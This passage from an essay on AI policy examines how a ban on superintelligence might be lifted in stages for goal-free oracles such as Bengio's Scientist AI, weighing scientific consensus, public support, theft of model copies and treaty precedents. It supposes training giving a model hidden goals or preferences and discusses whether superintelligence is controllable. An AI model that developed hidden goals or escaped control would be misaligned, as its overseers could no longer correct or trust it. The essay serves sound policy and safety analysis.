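The ban could instead cover oracles, and scientists could agree to lift it for them before lifting it for agents. Bengio, who signed the Statement, appears to hope for something like this. In Hardin's press release, he writes that safely advancing toward superintelligence would require systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". His own Scientist AI is an obvious candidate for meeting the misalignment part of that requirement, because it is meant to have no goals.

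Lifting a ban in stages is also a familiar idea in this field. Finke imagines an agreement under which governments raise a limit on training each time they meet a condition. They could permit larger predictors in the same way while keeping the ban on agents.

The Statement neither provides for lifting the ban in part nor rules it out. But its first condition concerns the development of superintelligence as a whole, and agreement that one design is safe would fall well short of agreement that development "will be done" safely by everyone who then attempts it. Bengio's requirement also covers malicious use, and protection against that would have to come from the guardrail.

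Evidence would be hard to get, because nobody could legally build the system scientists were supposed to judge. Scientists could study weaker predictors, as LawZero intends to, and extrapolate. But a preference that barely affected a small model might have serious consequences in one that people trusted with every important question. Scher and colleagues' training limit would also prevent even the weaker predictors from being very large.

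A ban on superintelligent agents would also remove part of the reason to hurry. Bengio wouldn't need a superintelligent Predictor to check agents that nobody may build, so the main remaining reason to build one would be what it could contribute to science.

Scientific consensus alone could not lift the ban, because the Statement also requires public support. In the American poll that accompanied it, 64 per cent of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, so a scientific consensus might persuade much of the public. But people who oppose superintelligence because they don't want to lose their jobs or rely on machines for judgement have the same reasons to oppose an oracle.

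### Signing a ban one expects to be permanent

The signatories disagree about whether anyone could ever meet the ban's conditions. Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin, describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry expects superintelligence to be "by definition" a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, scientists would be mistaken to reach the consensus that the ban requires.

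Someone who believes superintelligence can't be controlled can still consistently sign a call to ban it until scientists agree that it can be. Demanding a ban until a condition is met doesn't imply that the condition can be met. On this view, the condition is harmless unless scientists wrongly agree that superintelligence can be controlled.

How much that possibility should worry them depends on how certain they are. Suppose a signatory is 95 per cent sure that nobody can control superintelligence. She thinks scientists would wrongly agree that it was controllable 2 per cent of the time if it wasn't, and rightly agree 60 per cent of the time if it was. If they did agree, the probability that they were right would be

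(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 61 per cent.

The consensus should change her mind a great deal, but a 39 per cent chance of an uncontrollable superintelligence is still far too high to accept. She would reasonably want stronger evidence than agreement, such as independently checkable proofs. If she were completely certain, no consensus could change her mind, and she should prefer a ban with no condition for lifting it.

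Yampolskiy now supports a permanent ban, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, also describes one. But a later Congress could repeal such a law. Similarly, Finke notes that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty can end it if they all consent, even if it has no exit clause.

Whether she can also accept an oracle, such as a general predictor, depends on what she thinks is uncontrollable. If she objects only to superintelligent agents, she can support lifting the ban for the oracle while keeping it for agents. If she thinks anything smarter than people in every field is uncontrollable, she can accept the protein designer but not the oracle, even if the oracle is called a tool.

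### What the consensus would have to be about

Before the ban could be lifted for an oracle, scientists would have to agree on its design and have good evidence that training hadn't given it goals. For Scientist AI, they would also have to either accept the informal arguments behind Bengio and colleagues' bound or find a way to measure the bound's two unknown factors. They would then have to repeat the examination for every later version.

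They would also have to agree that other people could not readily turn the oracle into an agent. This is mostly a question about security and access. Suppose 20 companies hold copies and each has a 1 per cent chance per year, independent of the others, of losing one to a thief. The probability that nobody steals a copy in ten years is

0.99^(20 × 10) ≈ 13 per cent.

With a single company it would be about 90 per cent. A customer could run the oracle in a loop without stealing a copy. The company would have to recognise such customers and refuse them, so the consensus would have to include computer-security specialists as well as AI researchers.

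Governments would also have to decide what to ask the experts. Finke considers asking for an overall forecast, such as the probability of human extinction over 25 years if the limits end. Such a forecast would account for theft and conversion, but governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts and resent being bound by their answer. The alternative is a list of technical problems that researchers must solve first, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Everyone could see when somebody had solved one, but a proof that an oracle has no goals would satisfy such a list even if thieves had already copied the oracle.

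Companies would put great effort into meeting whatever condition governments chose, whether or not that made AI safer, and opponents might try to keep limits that were no longer needed. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty, so there is little precedent. He recommends starting with a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions. To get governments to sign, he would let them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. A government that feared a rival's progress could therefore leave long before the experts agreed.
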